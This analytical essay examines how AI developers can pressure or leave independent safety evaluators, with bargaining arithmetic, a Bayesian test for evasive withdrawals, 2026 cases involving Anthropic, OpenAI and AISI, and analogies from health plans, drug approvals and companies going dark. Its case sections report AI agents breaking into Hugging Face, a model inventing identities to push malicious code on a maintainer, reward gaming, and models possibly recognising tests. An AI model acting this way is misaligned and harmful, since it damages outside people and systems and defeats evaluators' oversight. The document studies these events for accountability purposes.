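Suppose access to a developer's models is worth 10 units to an evaluator, and softening a report would lose it credibility worth 2 units. The evaluator thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the developer will leave if the evaluator refuses to soften the report. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so it softens the report. It would do the same at any chance of exit above 0.2, so a developer can get its way even if the evaluator thinks the developer is probably bluffing.

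These units measure only the evaluator's losses. If the missing paragraph would have warned a hospital against relying on the model, the public might lose much more than 2, but the public has no part in the negotiation.

The calculation also assumes that the threat happens only once. A developer that gets its way will probably try again with its next model, and other developers may hear that threats work. If one refusal would convince everybody that they don't, refusing brings an expected loss of 3 and prevents further threats, while yielding to this threat and one more brings a loss of 4. In that case, the evaluator should refuse the first time.

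The evaluator has less reason to refuse if refusing doesn't deter later threats. Each refusal then brings another 0.3 chance of losing the developer, so the expected loss from always refusing is 5.1 over two threats, 6.6 over three and 7.6 over four, compared with 4, 6 and 8 from always yielding. Always refusing therefore has the smaller expected loss only if the evaluator expects at least four threats. An evaluator that would run out of money without this developer may be unable to plan that far ahead.

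More members or independent funding can change the result, as the table shows for a single threat.

| The evaluator's position | Loss if the threat is carried out | Expected loss from refusing | Cost of softening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It relies on one developer | 10 | 3 | 2 | Soften |
| A grant replaces money and free computing worth 4 | 6 | 1.8 | 2 | Refuse |
| It tests five developers, and access to each is worth 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | Refuse |
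| It tests five developers, access to each is worth 10, and all would demand the same favour | 10 | 3 | 10 | Refuse |
| It tests five developers, access to each is worth 5, and all would leave together | 25 | 7.5 | 2 | Soften |

Having several members usually helps the evaluator, because it loses less of its work when one leaves and has more reason to refuse a favour that it would have to repeat for the others. But having several members can make matters worse if one departure leads to more. A grant makes up for only part of the loss, since it can cover salaries but can't provide access to an unreleased model.

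### How far evaluators depend on developers

Assessors depend on developers most obviously for money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes many assessors as relatively small and therefore vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess. In an October 2026 CNBC report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked what happens to an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

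Some evaluators have become better protected since 2025. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

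Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for embedded assessors, although it has said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator whose owners would welcome such an offer has another reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

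Even an evaluator that takes no fees depends on developers for access. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Developers can also decide how long a test lasts. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, but it received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard used by several evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

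OpenAI also sets different terms for each of its four evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an evaluator's team and chooses which employees they may speak to. Some contracts stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters, which saw one. A developer with these powers has less need to threaten to leave, because it can block some of the evidence for an unfavourable finding.

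Accounts differ on how much control developers want. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text.

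The best evidence that fear of losing access affects reports comes from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Neither said that OpenAI had threatened them or that they had changed a conclusion, and feedback can make a report more accurate as well as milder.

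Evaluators have some power too. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

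Apollo can also report that it could not reach a conclusion, and Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects that it will probably have to. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI kept evidence from Apollo, it might therefore have to explain a report full of unanswered questions.

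OpenAI would also have found it hard to dismiss its evaluators that autumn. In the week OpenAI announced the four agreements, California sued the company over incidents including the Hugging Face break-in, and IT Pro described it as acting under political pressure. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. The evaluators' position may weaken once the political pressure fades.

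### OpenAI's 2023 remark about leaving Europe

The best-known public suggestion that a frontier developer might leave concerned a law, the EU's AI Act. On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that Altman's main concern was the draft's "high risk" category, which carried extra safety requirements and might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4.

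European politicians did not give way. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, said the rules "cannot be bargained", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Two days after his original remark, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". The Decoder (2023) observed that the company had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

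Altman may have meant the remark as a prediction, since he also said that there were "technical limits to what's possible". As a threat, it was easy to make and withdraw but hard to believe. Leaving would have cost OpenAI a great deal, and the EU did not need OpenAI's consent to pass a law. The remark was also public, so any politician who gave way would have done so in front of voters. A voluntary evaluator has none of these protections. It negotiates in private and needs the developer's permission to do its work, and a developer that stopped submitting models could go on selling them to the same customers.

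### Why developers may need a right to leave

The freedom to leave may persuade some developers to join. METR's pilot let participants leave silently. According to METR, it also involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. Participants could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the final report. They may have accepted these terms because they could withdraw, though METR does not say so.

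The bargaining example shows when an evaluator should accept this trade. Suppose that 90% of developers would join an arrangement they could leave freely, and that each would then get one report softened. The evaluator can expect 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2 units per developer invited. If developers had no right to leave, it could write frank reports and keep the full 10 units from each member, but more than 72% of developers would have to join for it to do better. Including the public's losses from softened reports would lower that threshold.

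Developers also have legitimate reasons to want a way out, such as doubts about the quality of the testing. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, as Mother Jones notes. A developer could reasonably worry about a damaging finding based on such work. However, it could publish a reply to a mistaken finding instead of threatening to leave, and the threat would work just as well against a correct finding.

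Reuters reports that AI companies also worry that embedded assessors could take trade secrets to rivals, and that one precaution under discussion is to stop assessors embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it could make a small evaluator more dependent on a single developer, which is when it has the most reason to soften a report.

A government evaluator may also come under political direction. In April 2026 the White House asked the new head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials felt the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. A company in a dispute with the government that tests its models could want to leave testing even if it expected to pass.

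## Judging whether a withdrawal was made to avoid a finding

Outsiders rarely learn why a developer kept a model from an evaluator, but they can often find out when it did so, what it knew at the time and whether other developers did the same. Anyone judging a case should collect these facts in a fixed order, because people who start with a suspicion can easily notice only what supports it.

### Collecting the facts

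An investigator first needs to know when the evaluator shared or published a bad result, when the developer decided to withhold the model, and when it released the model. The date of the decision is usually the hardest to find, since newspapers tend to report a withdrawal only after the model is on sale. If the developer decided before the evaluator had any bad result, it can't have been reacting to one, though its own tests may already have worried it.

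The investigator then lists what the developer knew on the day it decided to withdraw. The list should include internal tests, early results from the evaluator and published findings about earlier models, but nothing that emerged later. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw six months after release, that doesn't show the developer expected it. The list should also include favourable evidence. A developer whose last model did badly may have strong evidence that the new one is better, and it would lose a chance to repair its reputation by skipping the test.

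Comparing a developer with others under the same pressure can help show why it withdrew. Suppose a government asks two companies not to send models abroad for testing, just after a foreign institute has published a damaging report on one of them. If both companies comply, the request is enough to explain their decisions. If only the criticised company complies, the request can't have been much of an obstacle, and that company needs a better explanation. The comparison works only if the companies have different motives. Two developers that both expect to fail might both leave, so one's departure wouldn't justify the other's.

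It also matters whether the developer withdrew from one evaluator or several. A company that only wants to avoid one institute's cyber tests doesn't need to shut out every other foreign agency, although a company with a very alarming model might want to.

The developer's stated reason is more convincing if it came before the bad result and applies to the developer's other models. For example, a security rule that a company announced in January and has followed ever since explains a withdrawal in June much better than a rule that first appears the day after a critical report. A late explanation may still be true, because companies are often slow to discuss confidential matters. A simple denial is almost no evidence, since a developer would issue one whether or not it was avoiding a finding.

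Next, the investigator checks whether the developer offered a substitute test. A good substitute covers the same risks, is run by an evaluator of similar skill and independence, and produces a report that the same people can read. A developer that swaps an institute that publishes its results for one that keeps them secret has still avoided a public finding.

Finally, the investigator waits to see whether the developer returns once the obstacle it complained of is gone. It should return on similar terms, with the model it withheld or at least the next one. A developer that comes back a year later with a much safer model may have waited until it could pass.

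### Combining the answers

The investigator can combine the answers using Bayes' rule. They start with the odds that a withdrawal is evasive, estimated before looking at the details of the case. For each fact, they estimate how often it occurs among evasive withdrawals and among innocent ones, divide the first figure by the second, and multiply the odds by the result.

Suppose a foreign institute publishes a damaging report on a model made by Larkfield, an invented developer. A month later Larkfield releases its next model without giving it to the institute. The figures that follow are illustrative, because nobody has collected the data needed for real ones.

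One withdrawal in five is evasive, so the odds of evasion start at 1 to 4. About 60% of evasive withdrawals come within weeks of a bad report, compared with 20% of innocent ones, so the timing multiplies the odds by 3. Larkfield also excluded every other foreign tester, which 10% of evasive developers and 40% of innocent ones do, so this divides the odds by 4. A rival also withheld its own new model that month, which happens in 20% of evasive cases and 40% of innocent ones, so the odds halve.

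| Fact | Multiply by | Odds of an evasive withdrawal | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any details | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Larkfield withdrew soon after a bad report | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| It excluded all foreign testers | 1/4 | 3 to 16 | 16% |
| A rival did the same | 1/2 | 3 to 32 | 9% |

On the timing alone, Larkfield looks almost as likely to be guilty as innocent. With all three facts, the probability of guilt is about 9%. If the investigator did not know how Larkfield had treated other foreign testers, the factor of 1/4 would drop out and the probability would be about 27%. If the investigator learned that Larkfield had kept supplying some of them, the probability would rise to 36%, because 90% of evasive developers do this and 60% of innocent ones do, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The investigator should therefore find out how Larkfield treated its other testers before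 spending much time on anything else.

Multiplying assumes that the facts are independent evidence, and often they aren't. If one government order caused both the exclusion of foreign testers and the rival's decision, the rival's decision adds almost no evidence once the investigator knows about the exclusion. Leaving out the final 1/2 gives 16% instead of 9%.

The starting odds matter just as much. In the earlier example of an arrangement with 100 developers, 20 of the 28 that left were avoiding a bad result. From those odds, the same three facts about Larkfield would give about a 48% chance that it left for that reason. Nobody knows the starting odds for real AI developers. The questions are still useful in an actual case, but putting numbers on it would make a guess look like a measurement.

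### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. This looks more suspicious than any other withdrawal by a frontier developer so far, but nobody has proved that any of them was made to avoid a finding. Proof would probably take an internal document or testimony from somebody involved in the decision, and neither is public.

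AISI had been testing Anthropic's models for at least a year. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In April 2026 AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

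In late July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes how models in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

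Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 four weeks after that report. On 9 September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, though the company had given similar American organisations access. AISI had never missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The date of Anthropic's decision is not public, so the decision could have come before the July incident.

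In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic also reported its own evidence about the new model, from a simulation of an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. If Anthropic had these results before the launch, it could expect Mythos 5.1 to look better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but it could also expect AISI to find the same kind of behaviour, at a rate Anthropic itself called concerning.

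### The case for evasion

The strongest evidence against Anthropic is how it treated the previous model. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI still tested it. The restriction alone therefore doesn't explain why AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1. Unless somebody else imposed the limit, "only American organisations have it" also describes Anthropic's decision as much as it gives a reason for it.

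AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, another model with advanced cyber capabilities, before its release in the same weeks. So any American policy against sharing models with Britain either did not cover Astra or allowed OpenAI to share it after some earlier step, such as an American review.

The American testers that had access were an imperfect substitute for AISI. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, was no longer publishing its assessments, whereas AISI had just published a detailed account of Mythos 5's behaviour. By relying on American testers, Anthropic avoided the evaluator most likely to publish a bad result. AISI also has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web.

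A bad result could also have cost Anthropic unusually large sums at that moment. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. That gives Anthropic a motive, but every company about to list its shares has the same motive, and most don't withhold a product from a tester.

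### The case for an American restriction

In his September letter to MPs, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, supported the innocent explanation by saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. His institute depends on Anthropic's goodwill, so he had reason to be charitable, but other evidence supports his account. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, and according to The Next Web it did not have Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic was therefore letting a foreign agency test the model that had behaved worse. A company worried mainly about embarrassing test results would more naturally have provided Mythos 5.1 instead, although ENISA might not have published its findings.

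Political pressure on Anthropic also came before AISI's report. The administration issued its export-control directive against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted it less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). After that, Anthropic had good reason to check with the US government before sending a more capable model abroad. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the government to widen access at home and abroad, according to Minval Politika.

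Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, though nobody confirmed it. According to the US official whom Kelly quotes, the White House request reported later that month reflected a policy for every new frontier model. If that was accurate, the policy also covered Mythos 5.1. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American officials had finished checking Astra first. No public account resolves this question.

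Anthropic also had a practical reason for delay that its reported explanation does not mention. After the July incidents, it stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models, and it did not announce that these had resumed until 31 August, the day before the launch. AISI may therefore have had no time to test the model. This would explain a missing cyber test, but not why AISI lacked access after 1 September.

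Finally, Anthropic disclosed much of what a test by AISI might have revealed. It published the 30% figure for Mythos 5.1 about a week after the launch, although a company that publishes its own bad results also chooses the test and writes the explanation. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff, but METR's assignment was to investigate four earlier incidents, so its work did not replace an independent test of Mythos 5.1 before release.

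American restrictions seem more likely than fear of AISI's tests to have been the main cause. They explain why ENISA also lacked the model and why OpenAI later received a similar request, which fear of the tests would not. It is still unclear why Mythos 5 and Astra were treated differently. Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing the date of its decision and any request it received from the government. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company that did not want another AISI report would have had little reason to argue with Washington.

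### Whether Anthropic came back

The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. But the White House request covered that launch, Claude Opus 5.5, so AISI's lack of access was not evidence of what Anthropic would have chosen.

The obstacle reportedly disappeared in October. According to The Straits Times, the reversal meant that American developers could share models with AISI without getting into trouble with the administration. They had no duty to do so. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan was "very confident" of access to the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent.

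Anthropic and AISI went on working together. On 23 October both published analyses of the July incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both found that newer models behaved much less aggressively than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised they were being tested. AISI was evidently still willing to qualify good news about Anthropic's models in public.

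Cooperation over an old incident is different from early access to a new model. It remains unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1, or tested any other Anthropic model before release, since the reversal. Anthropic has given some foreign agencies access to its Mythos models. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reported in November that India's computer emergency response team was using one, but did not state the version. The Indian agency was looking for weaknesses in software, not assessing the model's safety. If Anthropic releases another model without giving AISI early access, and no American request prevented that access, the innocent explanation will become much harder to defend.

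### Anthropic pauses outside cyber evaluations

Anthropic probably did not pause outside cyber testing to avoid a finding, though the pause looks suspicious at first because it stopped the kind of evaluation that had just embarrassed the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the pause followed incidents in which its models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, had reached real computer systems from inside evaluations. The damaging findings were already public or about to be, so the pause could not have prevented them.

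The pause also applied to every outside organisation running cyber evaluations on unreleased models. Anthropic briefly stopped its own cyber evaluations too, and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares this suspension in detail with OpenAI's earlier two-week pause in some training, which followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. A company looking for an excuse to avoid outside testers would not need to hold up its own training, which puts it at a disadvantage when rivals are releasing new models.

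By 31 August Anthropic had allowed outside cyber evaluations to resume, under conditions it asked every such tester to accept. By default, the testing environment has no internet access. Testers must confirm that a challenge can be solved, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it in real time. These conditions limit what an evaluator can discover, since AISI saw Mythos 5's behaviour only because the model could reach the live internet. But they are similar to the conclusions AISI had reached about its own mistakes. It acknowledged that some of its instructions had wrongly led models to believe they could not solve the task within the rules, and that nobody had monitored the runs in real time.

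Letting a developer write the safety rules for its own testers still carries some risk. If Anthropic later refused access to a tester over a minor breach of these conditions, an investigator would need to check whether it had enforced them equally against testers that had published nothing unfavourable.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a different kind of safeguard when it removed a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. It had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. In the new text, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

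According to Anthropic's August post, the company was training Claude Mythos Preview in February, and it discarded three days of that training after seeing the model game its rewards. Anthropic was therefore building a much more capable model the same month it gave up the promise to stop. It may have foreseen that the promise would soon become inconvenient, though nothing public shows that it expected Mythos Preview to trigger a pause.

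Other developers made similar changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports on a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. This is weaker evidence in Anthropic's favour than it might seem, because all four companies were building more capable models and competing with each other, and so had a reason to abandon a promise that might soon require them to pause.

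Even if Anthropic dropped the pledge because it expected to break it, this would be closer to changing a rule before it applies. It would not be pre-emptive exit from a testing arrangement, because Anthropic itself would have decided whether the condition for a pause had arisen, so there was no outside finding to avoid.

### Two disputes from 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published detailed safety information only weeks later. In August 2025 a group of about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring them. Companies can publish late to protect a launch from bad news, or because they are in a hurry and the paperwork isn't ready. To tell which explanation applies, an investigator would need to know which results Google had before the launch and whether it treated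 other models the same way. Google did eventually publish, which counts slightly in its favour.

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025 is easier to classify. It was not a withdrawal, because Meta had never joined. The company objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, which applied to all its models and did not depend on any particular test. Other large developers signed, so the Code was not impossible to accept, but Meta could have objected to its terms without expecting to fail under them.

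### OpenAI stays with AISI

OpenAI also had reasons to be wary of AISI in the summer of 2026, but it still gave AISI the Astra model before release. On 4 August, AISI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions. Three days later, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which meant an outside evaluator might well find something alarming.

AISI published unflattering results about Astra on 28 September. Two weeks later Narayan still expected AISI to test OpenAI's models before release.

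OpenAI's example shows that a developer can submit a model it has reason to worry about and remain in testing after a bad result, but it doesn't show that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 out of fear. OpenAI probably had less to lose, because it had already announced that Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands and had released the model before AISI's results came out. AISI's August report had also been much worse for Anthropic, whose model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. A developer that stays with one evaluator may still be less open with others. By December, Apollo Research was complaining that OpenAI had given it narrower access than promised.

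## What other industries show about who leaves before a bad result

There are too few AI cases to measure how often developers leave testing because they expect to fail. Researchers have measured something similar in other industries where hundreds of organisations faced the same choice under the same rules. American health plans could stop publishing their quality scores, drug companies could withdraw an application before European regulators gave an opinion on it, and small listed companies could stop filing accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

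### Health plans that stopped publishing their scores

Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are American insurers that mainly cover care from a set network of doctors and hospitals. In the late 1990s they could send quality data to the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit that accredits them. The data included the shares of women who had received a mammogram and of heart-attack patients who had received beta-blockers. An HMO could let NCQA publish its scores, submit them privately, or submit nothing. It could still get full accreditation if it refused publication, so it lost little by refusing.

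McCormick and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, ranked HMOs on nine quality-of-care measures, divided them into thirds, and checked which were still publishing their scores a year later. Of the 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 (49%) had stopped by 1998. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) had stopped by 1999. After adjusting for the type of plan and how it collected its data, the odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high in the bottom third as in the top third in the first year, and 5.7 times as high in the second, though the second estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 17.7).

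These ratios compare odds, and reading them as ratios of probabilities exaggerates the difference between plans. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reported them this way, saying that the worst plans were between three and four times more likely to stop in the first year. If 35% of the best plans stop, odds 3.6 times as high mean that about 66% of the worst plans stop, which is less than twice the share. When McCormick and colleagues compared probabilities on individual measures, plans in the bottom third were 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to stop as plans in the top third in the first year, and 2.2 to 7.0 times as likely in the second.

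Ratios of probabilities multiply the odds, as in the Larkfield example. Knowing only that a plan had stopped publishing in 1998 should have roughly doubled the odds that it was in the bottom third rather than the top third. In 1999, when fewer than half as many plans stopped, the same fact was usually stronger evidence. This fits the earlier argument that a departure is more informative when few participants leave for innocent reasons.

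Cost doesn't explain most of the departures, because about half of the plans that stopped publishing still collected their data and sent it to NCQA. McCormick and colleagues thought it most likely that plans feared, or already knew, that they would score badly again. The researchers had no direct evidence of what executives were thinking, and some executives may have believed the scores were unfair, since outside auditors had not checked every plan's data. The researchers also had to use the previous year's scores, but plans saw their new scores before deciding whether to publish. This probably made the link between low scores and leaving look weaker than it was, because a plan whose score had improved would have had little reason to stop publishing.

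NCQA disputed the finding and called its system "effective", according to The Harvard Crimson. It had pointed out that plans that disclosed their scores performed better than plans that didn't. But a 1998 NCQA report included only 88 of the 161 plans that had stopped publishing their scores, while McCormick and colleagues also counted the plans that had left the programme altogether.

The number of participants also hid many of the departures. In 1998, 161 plans stopped publishing, but another 130 started, and the total fell only from 329 to 292. The published average could therefore have improved while the quality of care stayed the same or got worse. Anyone who judges an AI testing arrangement by how many developers belong to it could likewise overlook those that left.

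A financial penalty may not be enough to stop organisations from withholding unfavourable results. American hospices lose money if they fail to report quality data to the government, yet *In Search of Hospice Information* raises the concern that some for-profit hospices deliberately withhold data that would make them look bad. It cites earlier research in which hospices that submitted no data were more often for-profit and had fewer nurses per patient, but this doesn't show how those hospices would have scored.

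### Drug companies that withdraw before an opinion

The clearest evidence of organisations leaving to avoid a bad finding comes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). An agency committee assesses each new drug, sends the company two rounds of questions, and then gives a positive or negative opinion. The company can withdraw its application at any time before the European Commission's final decision. But under EU rules, the agency publishes the withdrawal and the company's reasons.

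*Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* (Hitsch and Seifert, 2026) covers all 330 withdrawals the agency published between 2006 and 2024. In 288 of them (87%), the committee had not been convinced that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. In another 25, the committee had not finished its review, and in 16 the company withdrew despite a positive opinion, mostly for strategic or economic reasons.

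The companies were fairly candid about this. In their withdrawal letters, 237 cited the agency's evaluation, another 10 cited the evaluation they expected, and another 49 cited marketing strategy. The committee's view was unfavourable in 288 cases, so at least 41 companies facing an unfavourable view gave another reason or none.

These figures don't show what share of failing applicants withdraw, because they leave out companies that stayed and were refused. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, counted both withdrawals and negative opinions for new medicines with a full set of evidence between 2021 and 2025. Companies withdrew 31 of the 47 unsuccessful applications, about two-thirds, before a formal opinion, and the other 16 received a negative one. The researchers also recorded how far each of the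 31 had got.

| When the company withdrew | Applications |
|---|---|
| Before receiving any questions | 1 |
| After the first round of questions, without answering | 9 |
| After answering the first round | 1 |
| After the second round of questions, without answering | 10 |
| After answering the second round | 10 |

All but one of the companies withdrew only after the agency had told them what was wrong. The exception left for commercial reasons after a takeover, according to press releases. The ten that answered both rounds had spent an average of 536 days under assessment before they withdrew. AI developers that see interim results get a similar warning, but over weeks rather than years.

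Pennings and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that advises on drug approvals, suggest that companies may withdraw to protect their reputation with investors and to control how they explain the failure. The agency also publishes less about a withdrawn application than about a refused one. These motives are plausible, but the researchers did not measure them.

Withdrawing can also give a company time to fix a problem. Manufacturing problems affected 15 of the 31 withdrawn applications but only 4 of the 16 refused ones. A company may need new data or another factory inspection to fix these, and the pauses in the assessment are often too short for that. It can withdraw, do the work and apply again. This avoids a negative opinion, but in the meantime patients don't get a drug that the agency considers inadequate.

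Some withdrawals have little to do with safety. Ebbers, Langedijk, Bouvy and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, surveyed companies that had applied through procedures run by national regulators. Companies had withdrawn from at least one country in 20 of 208 procedures, and said that most withdrawals were not over safety concerns. Only 16 of the 58 companies invited replied. A drug can also fail because it doesn't work well enough, and doubts about efficacy were the most common objection in Hitsch and Seifert's cases.

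### Companies that stop reporting to investors

An American company with fewer than 300 registered shareholders can generally stop reporting to the SEC, even if thousands more people own its shares through brokers. After "going dark", as investors call this, the company no longer has to file accounts, but its shares can still trade on less regulated markets.

Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, found 484 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004 and compared them with 2,061 that could have done so but kept reporting. About 300 of the 484 went dark in 2003 and 2004, after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act had made reporting more expensive. In their press releases, managers usually blamed the cost. Many were probably telling the truth, because the companies that went dark were smaller, had performed worse and were closer to financial distress. Such companies struggle most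 with costs that don't shrink with the business.

Other evidence suggests that some managers wanted to avoid scrutiny. Companies were more likely to go dark if they had fewer independent directors, more cash than they had good uses for, or large gaps between reported profits and cash flow, which can indicate manipulated accounts. After the Act, financial distress became a weaker predictor of leaving and spare cash a stronger one. Only 44 of the 484 companies posted accounts online after leaving, and another 17 were willing to send them by post. A company that had left only to save on auditors and lawyers could still have posted simple accounts at little expense.

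The study also found that shares in these companies fell by an average of 7.5% relative to companies of similar size over the day of the news and the day after, and by 9.9% over about two weeks. Part of the fall probably reflected bad news about the business, since investors could infer that the company no longer expected to grow or raise money. Shares fell further at companies that spent heavily on research, whose prospects are hard for outsiders to judge.

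Investors also seem to have worried about losing oversight. Share prices fell less for companies that still had to report to someone, such as banks, which reported to their regulators, and companies in states that required them to give shareholders financial accounts. A law that kept AI developers under oversight after they left a voluntary arrangement would make leaving less useful to them, but it might also make outsiders less suspicious of those that left.

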